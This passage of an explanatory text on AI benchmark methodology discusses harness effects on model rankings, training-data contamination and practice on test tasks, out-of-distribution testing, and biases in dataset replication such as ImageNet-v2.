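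Ten times as many tasks raise the reliability by only 0.02. Spreading the original 100 runs over four harnesses raises it by 0.11.

The picture changes if the aim is to rank fixed systems, each consisting of one model in one harness. The effects of the harness then count as part of what the test should detect:

R = (V_M + V_H + V_MH) / (V_M + V_H + V_MH + (V_TM + V_TH + 3.29)/n_T)

If the remaining variances are also 1 and there are 50 tasks, R is 0.97. The same tasks can therefore be enough to rank systems but not nearly enough to rank the models inside them.

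Hardy and colleagues found this pattern on all nine benchmarks. Reliability ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for ranking fixed systems, but from 0.148 to 0.841 for ranking models. Unlimited tasks would have raised the reliability for ranking models by at most 0.097. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-navigation benchmark with 300 tasks, it would have risen from 0.148 to 0.153. With extra tasks alone, it could exceed 0.75 on only two benchmarks, CORE-Bench Hard and SciCode, which both test scientific programming. These figures are for rankings, and absolute scores were less reliable on every benchmark.

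They also estimated how closely two harnesses would agree if each tested the same models on the same tasks. This inter-harness reliability ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. The estimates are very uncertain, and the 95% interval for Online-Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.577.

Such wide intervals are unsurprising, because each benchmark has only two or three harnesses. On USACO, a set of competitive programming problems, only one of the 13 models ran in both harnesses. One model provides very little evidence of how a harness's effect varies between models, so the USACO estimate must depend heavily on the researchers' assumptions. A low reliability therefore means that the existing results cannot support a confident ranking of models, but it does not establish that another harness would reverse the ranking.

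Testing models on several benchmarks helps for a similar reason. A model may be unusually good at web navigation, and adding more web tasks will not correct for that if the claim is about work in general. Hardy and colleagues project that spreading a fixed number of tasks over all nine benchmarks would raise the reliability of model rankings across varied tasks from about 0.44 to 0.75. The full set of HAL tests cost more than $47,000. Hardy and colleagues estimate that using about 14 tasks from each benchmark would cost $8,144 and still give a reliability of 0.71.

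As a check, they compared their model estimates with rankings on four benchmarks left out of the analysis. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings have the same order and about 0 if they are unrelated. It averaged 0.79 for their estimates and 0.46 for a plain average of HAL scores. Each comparison had only 6 to 20 models, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain. Even in the pooled analysis, many neighbouring models were almost as likely to be in the reverse order.

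### Swapping the harness in a controlled test

Existing leaderboards are missing many combinations of model and harness. Li and colleagues avoided this by running all five models in all four harnesses on the same tasks. They also tested two developers' own harnesses, each with that developer's model. The largest reversal was on Terminal-Bench 4, a benchmark of hard command-line work. Claude Opus 5 solved 36 of the 63 tasks in OpenHands and GPT-6 Astra solved 31. In PI, Claude solved 19 and GPT solved 38. GPT also led in the other two harnesses, by 17 and 13 points.

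Claude's lead in OpenHands is only five tasks, which a second run might erase. The change between harnesses is harder to attribute to chance. Claude solved 17 fewer tasks in PI than in OpenHands and GPT solved seven more, so the gap between them moved by 38 points.

Cost also depended on the pairing of model and harness. GPT-6 Astra cost $4.66 per task in PI, where it scored 60%, and $19.94 in DeepSeek Harness, where it scored 52%.

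Some swap tests are much smaller. Switching between τ-bench's original harnesses shifted scores by up to 0.267 and changed the ranking of models, but each combination was tested on only 15 tasks, so the largest shift amounts to four tasks. When Zhang, Motaali and colleagues repeated one combination without changing anything, its score moved by 0.13, or two tasks. A grid like this can suggest that harnesses matter, but measuring how much they matter requires repeat runs.

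Even a well-run comparison of harnesses does not isolate the effect of one feature. The four harnesses in Li and colleagues' study differ in their tools, memory and stopping rules. "High" reasoning effort may also mean different amounts of thinking in different harnesses. openJiuwen is a toolkit, so the researchers had to build an agent from it. On two of the three benchmarks, they made this agent remind the model how much time was left, which may explain some of openJiuwen's good results there.

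### Whether the model or the harness matters more

Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that on long tasks, among models of similar strength, the harness often matters more than the model. On SWE-bench Pro, the six leading models in one shared harness scored within 4.9 points of one another. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 9.5 points higher in its developer's own harness, Claude Code, than in the shared one.

However, the choice of models and harnesses makes the harness look more important in this comparison. The six leading models were bound to score close together because an evaluator picked them for having the highest scores. A mix of strong and weak models would have widened the range between models. The two harnesses were also more likely than most pairs to differ, since one was shared and Anthropic had built the other for its own models.

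Other studies reach different conclusions. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of the ALE-Claw harness in which scores varied more across models than across harnesses. They also cite *The Scaffold Effect*, in which swapping harnesses changed success rates only a little but changed the cost of a solved task by up to 40 times. From a pooled analysis, Hardy and colleagues estimate about an even chance that scores vary more across harnesses than across models. They also estimate an 84% probability that harnesses vary more than models in which tasks they help to solve. Two harnesses can therefore have the same average score but solve different sets of tasks.

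The disagreement partly reflects which models and tasks each study used, as Li and colleagues' own scores illustrate. The differences among the 20 combinations of five models and four harnesses can be divided into a part due to the models' averages, a part due to the harnesses' averages and a remainder. The remainder contains the interaction and chance. Li and colleagues did not report this division, but it follows from their published scores:

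| Benchmark | Model | Harness | Interaction and chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| TUA-Bench (general terminal use) | 33% | 30% | 37% |
| ALE-CLI (professional work) | 33% | 36% | 31% |
| Terminal-Bench 4, all five models | 88% | 2% | 10% |
| Terminal-Bench 4, three strongest models | 48% | 11% | 41% |

On the first two benchmarks, model and harness contribute about equally to the differences in scores. On Terminal-Bench 4, the models account for nearly all of the differences, mainly because two of the five models failed most tasks in every harness. Without those two, the models' share falls to about half. The share depends on the benchmark and the models tested, so no single percentage could describe how much models matter in general.

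Dividing the last column further would require repeat runs. The first two benchmarks have around 100 tasks each, and Li and colleagues counted one run of each task, so chance alone could move a score by a few points and may account for much of the remainder on those two benchmarks.

Whether the harness "dominates" can also depend on how the interaction is counted. In their main claim, Zhang, Xu and colleagues add the interaction to the harness's share, and this combined share is larger than the model's in every row of the table except the third. Their proposed test of the claim instead compares the average variance across harnesses with the average variance across models. Both averages include the whole interaction, so it cancels, and the test compares the harness's share alone with the model's. By that test, the model is ahead in every row except the second. On Terminal-Bench 4 with the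 three strongest models, harness plus interaction leads the model 52% to 48% by the first method, while the model leads the harness 48% to 11% by the second.

Some researchers expect the harness to matter less as models improve, since a better model makes fewer mistakes for a harness to catch. According to Li and colleagues, *Harness-Bench* found that weaker models were more sensitive to the choice of harness. They saw the same pattern on TUA-Bench, where the two strongest models' scores varied by 5 and 7 points across the four harnesses, and the other three models' scores varied by 9 to 14.

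Terminal-Bench 4 shows the opposite. Claude Opus 5's score varied by 27 points across harnesses, while that of the weakest model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, varied by only 6. A bad harness can't lower a score much when the model already fails almost everything, just as extra reasoning effort can't raise GPT-6 Astra's score much when it is already 97%. Harness effects are probably largest on tasks that a model can only just do. If so, the effect would shrink on today's tasks as models improve, but it could return on harder ones.

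### One harness for every model, or the best one for each

One remedy is to run every model in the same harness. A developer then cannot gain on its rivals through a better harness, and any difference in scores is a difference between models in that harness. ARC Prize uses its Standard harness for this purpose. It regards the harness as minimal and neutral between providers, and believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions.

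A shared harness can still suit one model better than another. OpenAI trains its models to keep their private reasoning during a conversation, so a harness that discards it runs them under conditions they were not trained for. It is unclear how much this would hurt a model trained differently. Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which further training inside a harness improved one model's score by 0.6 points with the harness its developer had made for it and by 22.6 points with OpenAI's Codex. How well a model works with a harness thus depends partly on training, and a harness that no model has trained in may be unfamiliar to all of them.

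The alternative is to run each model in the harness that suits it best. OpenAI recommends using the settings it deploys in its own products, since those match real use. This approach is better for finding out what a model can achieve, which matters when assessing whether it could do something dangerous. But the scores then also reflect how much work people have put into each harness. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite an automated search for a better harness that raised GPT-5.4's score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0%. A rival model without a tuned harness would be at a disadvantage.

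The best harness is also hard to identify. For four of the five models in Li and colleagues' study, the highest-scoring harness changed from one benchmark to another. The developer's own harness was not reliably the best either. Claude scored highest with Claude Code on two of the three benchmarks, and GPT never scored highest with Codex. When an evaluator tries many harnesses and keeps the highest score, that score will partly reflect luck, so the evaluator should test the chosen model and harness again on new tasks.

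Averaging over several harnesses is a third option, and it is what Hardy and colleagues recommend for claims about a model. The choice between these rules changes the answer even when every score stays the same. On Terminal-Bench 4, Li and colleagues' results give:

| Harness | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands for both | Which model does better in OpenHands? | Claude leads by 8 points |
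| PI for both | Which model does better in PI? | GPT leads by 30 points |
| Average of the four shared harnesses | Which model does better in a typical harness? | GPT leads by 13 points |
| Each developer's own | Which developer's system does better? | GPT leads by 6 points |
| The best one found for each model | Which model can reach the higher score? | GPT leads by 3 points |

The third question depends on what counts as typical. Four harnesses that happened to be available are not a random sample, and nobody has a list of all harnesses to sample from. Still, an average over the four is less sensitive to a single odd design than a score from one harness.

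Zhang, Xu and colleagues accept either a locked harness or a test that varies the harness systematically, if the evaluator publishes each harness's details. ARC Prize now reports scores from both of its harnesses and labels each one. The labels also matter when comparing models with people. ARC Prize ran Astra in another harness, PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run code. For some games, Astra built a small library of tools. The human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats the PRO-LONG results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

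## What the model had already met in training

Training inside a particular harness can make a model work better in that harness. Training can also prepare a model for the test items in three ways. The training data may include the exact item, perhaps with its answer. It may include a near copy, such as a paraphrase or the same arithmetic problem about different people. Or it may include other examples of the same type of task, such as thousands of other multiple-choice questions. The first two cases are called contamination.

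Developers broadly agree that test items do not belong in training data. Training on material that resembles the test is more contested, and Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, do not regard it as misconduct. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a deliberate version, in which a small classifier picks out the documents that most resemble benchmark examples and the developer trains on the top 10% of the text, which need not contain any test questions.

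### When an item is easier for one model only

In the Rasch model, an item's difficulty b is the same for every system. A memorised answer breaks this assumption, which we can see by adding a term for exposure:

P(success) = σ(θ − b + γ · e)

Here e is 1 if the model has met the item and 0 if it has not, and γ is how much the exposure helps. If Models A and B both have ability 0 and an item has difficulty 2, each has a 12% chance of passing without exposure. If A has met the item and γ is 4, A's chance rises to 88%. The item's effective difficulty is then −2 for A and 2 for B, so no single number describes how hard it is. ADeLe's atypicality scale cannot capture this difference because it gives each item one rating for all models.

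Shared items also no longer give a reliable comparison of the models' abilities. Difficulty still cancels when A and B attempt the same item, but γ does not, so A appears 4 units more able than B. An analyst may notice that A passes some items surprisingly often if it saw only those few in training, but if it saw all of them, only different items can separate exposure from ability.

Practice on the type of task acts more like ability, because it helps with new items as well as old ones. Near copies of test items fall in between, because a model trained on a paraphrase may recall the answer or may have learned a method that works on similar questions.

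### Searching the training data

A developer can search its own training data for test items, but a search for identical text misses a lot. *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes that paraphrased items get past such filters, and that items can also enter through datasets derived from the benchmark. A developer can also fit a model to a test without training on its items, by trying many versions of the model on the test and keeping the one that scores best.

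*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) reports a more thorough search, which compared its 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks to find identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. The search covered only the wording of the tasks, not the reference answers, so it could not find an answer that had leaked without its question. Checking the tasks a developer adds also does not show what web text the underlying model was trained on earlier, in its general training.

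Outsiders usually cannot search the data at all. They have to infer exposure from how a model behaves.

### Fresh items and altered items

One way to check whether a model met a benchmark in training is to write new items that match the old ones and see whether its score falls. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI did this for GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school-level word problems published in 2021. People wrote roughly 1,200 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from a language model. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the strongest models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's text word for word tended to have larger drops, which suggests that memorisation was part of the cause.

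A drop in score is evidence of memorisation only if the new items are no harder than the old. The Scale AI researchers compared the two sets on the number of steps in the solutions and the size of the answers, and checked that people solved about as many problems from each set in a fixed time. The models with no drop are a further check on difficulty, since harder items should have lowered their scores too, unless those scores were already near 100%.

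If the new items are harder, evaluators can estimate how much harder by testing a model trained before the old items existed. Suppose this model scores 80% on the old items and 77% on the new ones, while the model being evaluated falls from 80% to 70%. Difficulty then explains about 3 of the 10 points that the second model lost, and exposure to the old items could explain the other 7.

Altering existing items takes less work than writing new ones. *GSM-Symbolic*, a 2024 paper from Apple, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated versions with different names and numbers. Scores fell by 1 to 9 points, depending on the model, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. The models may have memorised the original numbers, but the new sums may also have been harder. In the paper's example template, the original total of 62 toys becomes a total between 100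 and 500. To detect memorisation, an evaluator should draw the new numbers from the same range as the old ones.

The Apple researchers also added a sentence that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. Scores then fell by up to 65 points, and by 17 for OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model. This tests distraction, since the extra sentence makes the problem harder even for a model that has never seen the original. All the models in both studies date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are out of date, but the same design works for any model.

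### Items dated after training

An evaluator can also use items that were still unpublished when the model's training data ended. *Task Contamination* (2023) compared how the GPT-3 series and several open models did on datasets released before and after 2021. The GPT-3 models did about 20 points better on the older datasets.

The newer datasets may also have been harder, which an evaluator could again check with a model whose training ended before either group appeared. A recent date also doesn't guarantee that a question is new to the model, because whoever wrote it may have reworked an old one.

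Using questions written after a model was trained does not remove the effect of practice. A model trained on thousands of competition problems will be better prepared for next year's competition, even though it cannot have seen the questions.

### SWE-bench Verified: two faults with opposite effects

SWE-bench Verified has 500 coding tasks based on real bug reports, or issues, from 12 public projects. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), a study by researchers at Microsoft, tested whether models remembered these projects. It gave each model an issue's text, without access to the project or a list of its files, and asked which file contained the fault. Models named the right file in up to 76% of cases, compared with at most 53% for issues from projects outside the benchmark.

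The second figure shows that a model can often guess a file from an issue without having trained on the benchmark. The 23-point gap is harder to interpret because the benchmark's projects are among the most widely used in Python, so a model might know how their files are organised without having seen the particular bugs. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) describes a finer test, which reveals an issue piece by piece, from general to specific, and records whether the model recalls nothing specific, the affected files, the logic of the fix, or the fix and its tests in detail. Detailed recall is much stronger evidence of exposure to the task than a correct file name.

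In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) identifies two separate faults:

| | Faulty tests | Contamination |
|---|---|---|
| What goes wrong | The tests reject correct solutions | The model has met the task or its fix in training |
| Effect on scores | Lowers them | Raises them |
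| How OpenAI looked for it | At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks | GPT-5 questioned three other models to draw out what they remembered |
| What it found | At least 59.4% of the 138 tasks had serious faults | Each model could reproduce details of some tasks |

The 138 tasks were those that OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Faulty tasks are bound to be more common in such a sample, so the 59.4% rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. The faulty tasks number 82, or about 16% of the 500. Some tests required details missing from the task description, such as a particular function name. Others checked extra features. For example, one task described only one of the three bugs its tests covered. If no system could pass those 82 tasks from the instructions alone, the highest possible score without prior knowledge would be about 84%. The best published score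 at the time was 80.9%.

To look for contamination, OpenAI gave GPT-5 each task with its solution and had it question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns. Gemini reproduced parts of a task's description and the exact lines of the fix when given only the task's identification number. GPT-5 could have leaked the solutions in its questions, so OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for leaks. The audit shows that these models had seen some of the tasks in training, but not how many points this added to their scores.

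Exposure in training is especially valuable on tasks with faulty tests, because it supplies what the instructions leave out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the instructions did not ask for. The model's private reasoning included a reference to a later version of the software that had introduced this parameter. Repairing the tests would help models that had not seen the tasks and reduce the advantage of those that had.

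OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified because it found fewer signs of contamination in Pro and no model that could reproduce a complete fix. It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks, now labels the older test "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

### Why newer models looked better

Contamination cannot explain every unfair advantage. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues studied 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. They split the models at November 2023, because developers' reports from about then began to mention practices such as adding instructions and answers to the general training data. They then compared newer and older models that had used the same amount of computation in training:

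A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θ · N + r + ε

Here A is a model's accuracy, C is its training computation, and r is the score from random guessing. Models do no better than guessing below the threshold c, and above it accuracy rises at rate α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. θ, which stood for ability in the Rasch model, is now the newer models' average lead over older ones at equal computation. That lead was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

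The researchers then gave every model the same fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower set of examples. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. Older models improved a lot and newer ones only a little, which suggests that the newer ones had already had this kind of practice. The gaps changed as follows:

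| Benchmark | Newer models' lead before fine-tuning | Size of the gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| MATH, hardest level | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The gap almost disappeared on MMLU and GSM8K but shrank much less on MMLU-Pro and the hardest MATH problems, where it remained statistically significant. The researchers suspect that their practice material was less suited to these two tests. Most of the practice questions had four options, for example, while MMLU-Pro has up to ten. When they cut the MMLU-Pro questions to four options, the same fine-tuning reduced the gap from 4.9 points to 1.6.

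Two further experiments support practice as the cause. In the first, the researchers used only older models and fine-tuned a copy of each. The copies gained 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' lead. When the researchers then fine-tuned both the originals and the copies, the difference between them was 0.6 points on each test.

The second experiment changed the form of the questions. ARC and HellaSwag, two other benchmarks, normally score a model by which answer it gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. In that form, newer models led by about 1 point or less. When the researchers listed the options and asked for a letter, as MMLU does, the leads rose to 12.0 and 11.4 points. The questions' content had not changed, so memorisation of it is unlikely to explain the larger leads. Newer models were mainly better at answering multiple-choice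 questions. Scoring MMLU by likely continuations reduced the newer models' lead there to less than a point.

### What the adjustment assumes

The adjustment assumes that an experimenter can bring every model to the same level of practice. This requires fine-tuning long enough that earlier practice stops mattering. It also assumes that practice after general training has much the same effect as practice mixed into it. There is some evidence for this, since a classifier given only computation and score could barely distinguish fine-tuned older models from newer ones.

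A gap of half a point is also limited evidence. In a separate causal analysis, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimate that newness had no effect on GSM8K scores apart from practice, but the standard error is 3.2 points, so the estimate is consistent with a real effect of up to about 6 points in either direction.

Working through 600,000 mathematics problems may also teach a model some mathematics. Equal scores afterwards would then mean that the models can reach the same level with the same preparation, not that they were equally able before. Whether practice is a confounder depends on which of these an evaluator wants to know. A skill learned through practice is part of a model's competence if the evaluator will use the model as it is, but practice on one test's format is a confounder if they plan to adapt the model to new work.

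The finding also applies only when comparing models that used equal computation. The largest newer models could still be much better than any earlier model because they used more. All 56 models appeared before mid-2024, so these figures don't show how much practice contributes to the scores of 2026 models.

### What later studies made of it

*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks, fine-tuning each model separately for each benchmark. After fine-tuning, the average agreement between benchmarks on the order of the models, measured by Kendall's τ, rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

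The rankings could agree without being right, because all of them might now reflect how easily a model can be fine-tuned. One result counts against this: before any fine-tuning, the researchers ranked base models by how well they predicted texts written in 2025, after every model's release, and this ranking agreed closely with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning (a τ of 0.78). The choice of benchmarks may still make the method look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers excluded six for anomalies in fine-tuning, such as failing to improve more than a fifth of the models. They also point out that many benchmarks no longer come with training questions and that some commercial developers do not easily allow outsiders to fine-tune their models.

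The choice of practice material is another weakness. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets. Its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset, so an evaluator could change the result of a comparison by choosing a different dataset.

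They propose training the model on the test's own questions instead, without the answers. The model first trains on a single solved example to learn the format. It then answers each test question 32 times and receives a reward for each answer that matches its most common one. To check that this did not just fit the model to those questions, they trained several models on half of MATH-500 and tested them on the other half. The scores on the two halves were almost the same.

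The single solved example can be essential. On a medical diagnosis test, a small model trained without it learned to answer "appendicitis" more than 99.9% of the time, because giving the same answer every time makes its answers perfectly consistent with each other.

### The dispute over Qwen and reinforcement learning

In 2025, the three kinds of exposure became rival explanations for a puzzling result. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding some of its answers, usually the correct ones. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues reported that rewarding correct answers raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, by 29.1 points, while rewarding answers at random still raised it by 21.4 points. Random rewards mostly did not help other families of models, such as Meta's Llama.

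Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so the gain must have come from something the model already had. Shao and colleagues attributed much of it to Qwen's useful habit of working through problems by writing computer code, even when it cannot run the code. The training made Qwen do this more often.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gives contamination as the cause instead. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the unfinished questions correctly. Llama-3.1-8B completed only 3.8%. On a set of questions published after the Qwen model, Qwen's completion rate was zero. Few explanations other than exposure to the questions in training fit this pattern.

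Qwen's earlier exposure to the questions does not prove that memory caused its gain from random rewards. The researchers therefore repeated the training with newly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have seen before. This time, only correct rewards produced steady improvement. The result fits their explanation, but the new problems were long calculations, unlike the varied problems in MATH-500, so the change of test altered the type of task as well as the model's prior exposure. A habit of writing code-like steps might help with one type of task and not the other. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines the model's internal workings and attributes the effect to shortcuts that retrieve memorised answers.

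Wang and Heckel put more weight on practice. Published versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with extra training led the base model by an average of 27 points, but the lead almost vanished once every version had practised on the test questions. This result alone cannot rule out memory, because their method also uses reinforcement learning on MATH-500 and might bring out the same memorised answers. Their results for a small Llama model are more informative, since the evidence of contamination concerns Qwen. With practice, the base version's score on MATH-500 rose from 0.6% to 40.5%, and the lead of a further-trained version shrank from 49.4 points to under 6. The initial score of 0.6% probably reflects failure to answer in the expected form more than inability to do the mathematics.

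Not every gain disappeared once all the models had been given practice. Versions trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, kept an advantage. The comparison may understate this advantage, because Wang and Heckel limited answers to about 3,000 tokens and such models tend to write long solutions. The original scores also came from other papers, so part of the shrinkage in gains may reflect different test conditions.

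A more direct test would repeat the training with random rewards, then measure the gain on MATH-500 and on newly written problems of the same kind and difficulty. A gain on MATH-500 alone would point to memory, while an equal gain on both would point to practice or a useful habit. A control group that learned only the answer format could help distinguish the last two.

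## In-distribution and out-of-distribution tests

A test question can be new to a model and still closely resemble thousands in its training data. A test is in-distribution if its items come from the same source and mix as the training data, and out-of-distribution if they differ from that data in some stated way. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, write the in-distribution condition as P_train(X, Y) = P_test(X, Y), where X is an input and Y its correct answer. Developers of a single-task model usually meet this condition by collecting examples and setting aside a random subset for testing.

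A high in-distribution score is good evidence that a model will keep succeeding on inputs of the same kind, but poor evidence of how it succeeds, because a shortcut that works on the training data also works on test items from the same source. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli et al., 2022) describes an example from datasets in which a model judges whether a second sentence contradicts the first. Models could often answer correctly without reading the first sentence, partly because second sentences with words like "not" were more likely to be labelled as contradictions.

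To test whether a model relies on negative words to detect contradictions, an evaluator can write contradictions without negative words, and sentences that have negative words but contradict nothing. Success on these items counts strongly against this shortcut, although the model may have another one that also works on them. If the model fails, it may have relied on negative words, or the new sentences may be harder to understand.

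New inputs can also be easier, and this can hide a shortcut. Yu and colleagues give a small artificial example from earlier research, in which a model predicts a number Y. It can use C, which is a cause of Y, or M, a noisy reading of Y taken afterwards:

C = random number with standard deviation s
Y = C + noise with standard deviation s
M = Y + noise with standard deviation 1

Suppose s is 3 in training. The best rule that uses only M has an average squared error of 0.95, and the best rule that uses only C has an error of 9, so training favours M. In the test, s is 0.1, and the M rule does much worse than the C rule, with an error of 0.90 against 0.01. It also does worse than always guessing zero, which would give an error of only 0.02 because Y varies so little in the test. An evaluator who compared only the M rule's training and test errors would miss this failure, because the error fell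 from 0.95 to 0.90.

### What can change between training and testing

Hupkes and colleagues classify changes by splitting the distribution of the data into two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

The first factor is how common each input is, and the second is which answers are correct for it. Either can change without the other.

| What changes | Usual name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs | Covariate shift | A translation model trained on edited text receives forum posts |
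| The relation between inputs and answers | Label shift or concept shift | "It doesn't run" is a complaint about software but praise for mascara |
| Both | Full shift | A translation model has to work with a new pair of languages |

A change of task also changes the correct answers. A rude sentence might need the label "negative" when the task is to judge its mood and "positive" when the task is to detect abuse. If the input doesn't indicate the task, no method could get both right, so a failure is not evidence about how general the model's method is. Hupkes and colleagues point out that adding the missing information, such as "this is a review of mascara" or an instruction, turns a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers into a change in the inputs. Because language models take instructions, most changes of task are changes in the input for them. The model may then fail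 because it did not follow the instruction, even if it has the skill.

The cleanest tests change only things that should not affect the answer. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked a language model whether an item's price lay between two limits. Accuracy fell when they replaced the dollar sign with a lira sign, although a model that compares the three numbers should do equally well with either currency.

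Huang and colleagues then used the model's internal workings to predict which of its answers to unfamiliar inputs would be right. For the price task, earlier research had found where in the network the model stores the result of comparing the price with the limits. The researchers copied that part of the model's internal state from a new question into its processing of old questions that it had answered correctly. If the model then gave the same answer to the old questions as it had given to the new one, they predicted that this answer was right. Across five tasks, this method predicted correctness on unfamiliar inputs better than earlier methods, by an average of 13.84% in AUROC. On these tasks, correct answers to unfamiliar inputs tended to come from the same internal process as correct answers to familiar ones. The method requires access to the model's internals and at least a partial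 account of how the model does the task, which nobody has for most tasks.

### ImageNet-v2: when matching on difficulty fails

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that researchers used for years to compare image-recognition models. In 2019, Recht and colleagues built a new test set, ImageNet-v2, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on it. The scores may have dropped because years of tuning had fitted the models to the old test images, or because the models were fragile and failed on images that differed only slightly from the old ones.

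Recht and colleagues had tried to make the new images as easy as the old ones. They showed each image to about ten online workers and recorded its selection frequency, the share of workers who agreed that it matched its label. They then chose new images with the same spread of frequencies as the old ones. For example, if 40% of the old goldfish pictures had a frequency between 60% and 80%, they chose four of the ten new goldfish pictures from that range.

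Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that this matching left the new images harder than the old ones. Ten votes are a noisy measure, and the two sets came from different pools. ImageNet's creators had already removed most of the confusing pictures from the old set, while the new candidates came straight from the photo-sharing site Flickr.

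Some invented numbers show how the bias arises. Suppose that 90% of workers select a clear image and 60% select an ambiguous one. The old set has 800 clear images and 200 ambiguous ones, and the new pool has 200 clear and 800 ambiguous. Ten workers vote on each image, and the researchers match images that received exactly eight votes:

| | Clear images with eight votes | Ambiguous images with eight votes | Share that are clear |
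|---|---|---|---|
| Old set | 155 | 24 | 87% |
| New pool | 39 | 97 | 29% |

The two groups have the same measured frequency, but most of the new images are ambiguous ones whose measured frequency was high by chance. If a model is 30 points more accurate on clear images than on ambiguous ones, it will score about 17 points lower on the new group, even though the model has not changed.

More votes reduce the bias but do not remove it. In a simplified version of the problem, Engstrom and colleagues show that the new set becomes a blend of the distribution the researchers wanted and the unfiltered pool:

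n/(n + α + β) · intended distribution + (α + β)/(n + α + β) · pool

Here n is the number of votes per image, and α and β describe the spread of frequencies in the pool. If α and β are both 2, the blend with 10 votes is 71% intended distribution and 29% pool. With 40 votes, the pool's share falls to 9%.

The original check could not reveal the problem because it used the same votes that had selected the images. In those votes, the new images had an average frequency of 73%, slightly above the old images' 71%. Engstrom and colleagues collected 40 new votes for each image and got averages of 80.7% for the new images and 85.2% for the old. They also repeated the matching on the original data with five votes per image instead of ten. The gap in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points, as expected if noisy votes cause part of it.

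They then estimated how well models would do on new images whose true frequencies matched those of the old ones:

| How the researchers handled difficulty | Average gap in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original matching | 11.7 points |
| Reweighting the new images using the 40 new votes | 5.7 |
| The same, with a correction for the noise that remains in 40 votes | 4.6 |
| A statistical model of the true frequencies | 3.6 (± 1.5) |

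The correction in the third row leaves out one vote at a time to see how much the estimate depends on the number of votes, then extrapolates to a case with no noise. The result in the fourth row depends on assumptions about the shape of the true frequencies, but it changed little when the researchers varied them.

The remaining 3.6 points could come from overfitting to the old test images, from small differences between the sets, or from bias that the correction misses. Engstrom and colleagues suggest two sources of such bias. Some workers select more images than others regardless of content, which adds noise. Workers' standards may also have changed over the years. Both the original and the later workers had accepted the old images, but only the later workers had accepted the new ones.

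Evaluators of language models can make the same mistake. Suppose someone replaces an old benchmark with new questions and matches the two sets on the failure rates of a few models or the time a few people take to answer. If the old questions were selected more carefully, the matched new questions will be harder, or more often faulty, than they look. A simple check is to remeasure the difficulty of both sets with people or models that weren't used in the matching.

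### Splitting a fall into three parts

A model's score may fall on a new test because of some mix of harder inputs, unfamiliar inputs, and changes in the correct answers to the same kinds of inputs. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) proposes a method called DISDE (distribution shift decomposition) to estimate how much each contributes.

Call the old distribution P and the new one Q. R_P(x) is the model's average error on input x when the old relation between inputs and answers holds, and R_Q(x) is its average error on x under the new relation. R_P and R_Q can only be compared on inputs that occur in both distributions, so Cai and colleagues define a shared distribution S, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both:

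s(x) ∝ p(x) · q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

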